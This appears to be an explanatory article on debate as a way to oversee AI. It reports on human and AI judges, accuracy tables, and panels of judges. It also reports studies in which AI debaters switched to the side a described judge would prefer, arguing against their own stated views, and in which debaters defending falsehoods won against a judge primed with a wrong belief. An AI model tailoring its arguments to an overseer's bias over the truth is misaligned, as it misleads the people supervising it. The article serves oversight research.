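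Some judges answered a different question about the same topic after the debate. For instance, after a debate about the American ban, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over to the new questions, but the evidence is weak because the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

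When the researchers combined individual verdicts into panels of three, majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. But in panels where most members had the wrong general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. When people discussed their verdicts in a group, they became more confident but no more accurate.

### The same questions with AI judges

By contrast, the AI judges' training data probably included many of the facts, and the five larger models were right at least 84% of the time before reading a debate.

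| Judge | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 6.57% | 1.01% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 3.03% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 5.10% | 5.61% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 4.04% | 5.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 2.63% | 8.95% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not (p = 0.068). People had much more room to improve, so the contrast in the paper's title is not quite a like-for-like comparison.

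Three small open models became less accurate, and the order of the arguments, which has nothing to do with truth or skilful persuasion, had a large effect on at least two of them. Google's Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 42.4% with the same change in order.

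To create AI judges with wrong beliefs, the researchers wrote a general belief into the judge's instructions. GPT-5.2 shows why they counted the two movements separately. It gave 198 verdicts with each belief:

| Belief in the instructions | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 171 | 26 | 0 | 197 |
| Wrong | 33 | 6 | 28 | 11 |
| Total | 204 | 32 | 28 | 208 |

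The debates barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 51.5% to 52.5%, but they affected the two judges in opposite ways. The judge with the correct belief became nearly perfect, while the judge with the wrong belief abandoned 28 of its 33 correct answers. After the debates, a debater defending a falsehood that fitted this judge's wrong belief won 94% of the time. Training debaters against such a judge would reward them for repeating its mistake.

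Claude Sonnet 4 moved in the same directions, but the changes were small enough to be chance. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved despite a wrong belief in their instructions, from 3.5% to 20.2% and from 17.7% to 26.8% respectively, though these scores are still very low. The prompt asked the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that stuck to the falsehood may have been following the instruction rather than holding a belief.

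### What debaters do when they know the judge's bias

The debaters in that study did not know what the judge believed, but several of the same researchers had previously studied debaters who did. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models for their own views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

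Each model then had to choose a side to defend before a judge whose description suggested a view opposite to the model's own. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might face a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge.

Expecting an opponent did not reliably prevent models from switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they expected a debate than when they expected to argue alone, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often.

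All four models nevertheless won more debates when they argued for their stated beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being given the models' beliefs, it rated those a model had written against its own stated belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

A simpler explanation that would fit both findings is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training often might. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of which debater defended it, and did so in 84.5% of its verdicts on average when both debaters wrote at the same time. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would win more when defending those opinions, even with weaker arguments. Their advantage would then come from matching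 the judge's existing opinions, which is closer to the critics' view. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers did not measure the judge's opinions beforehand.

The study also cannot show whether debaters gained by switching sides, because the researchers described a biased judge to them but told the real judge to be objective. The questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers could not measure the judge's accuracy.

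### Supervisors who expect the AI to be right

A supervisor who knows nothing about a question may still start with a strong belief that the AI is usually right. Even if this belief is accurate, it can lead the supervisor to approve the AI's mistakes. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could then consult an AI model and change their answers. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that it answered three of the four correctly.

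People who consulted the model scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, much like a debate with no rebuttals. These participants deferred less to the model's answer. For someone who started at 50%, the average shift would have raised the probability they gave the model's answer to about 74%, compared with 83% for someone who had not read the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions the model got wrong. They were not clearly more accurate across all questions, and their stated probabilities were less accurate.

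In a second experiment, people read longer answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 guided their research. Research does not remove the bias if people mostly notice evidence that supports the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that a judge should ideally not know which side the model favours. Researchers can arrange this by assigning two answers to two debaters. It is harder with a proposer and a critic, because the judge knows that one AI has already chosen the disputed solution. A judge who expects the proposer to be competent may discount a correct objection. The critics in the 2026 training runs had the opposite effect and persuaded judges to reject good solutions, but those judges were AI models.

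### Can AI models replace human judges?

An average session in the Covid experiment took 11 minutes. At that pace, people would need about 9,400 hours to judge the debates in 100 training steps of the 2026 maths runs by Wells and colleagues, so developers will have to leave most verdicts to AI models.

Good results with human judges are not enough to justify using an AI model as the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates that helped human judges did not help Claude Sonnet 4 and may have made it less accurate. Developers need to test the model they intend to use, present the arguments in both orders, and measure how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one as well as its overall accuracy.

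A judge's confidence would not reliably show which verdicts are wrong. Human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. In the experiments with AI panels, judges were more confident in answers that matched the belief given in their instructions, whether those answers were right or wrong.

Using several AI judges helps only under some conditions. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different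 personas, so the experiment does not show whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

People could still judge a sample of debates to check the AI judge. In the Covid experiment, GPT-4o and the human judge disagreed on about a third of debates, and someone would have to find out which was right each time. Tests on questions with known answers would take less human time, but they can reveal only beliefs that developers already know are wrong.
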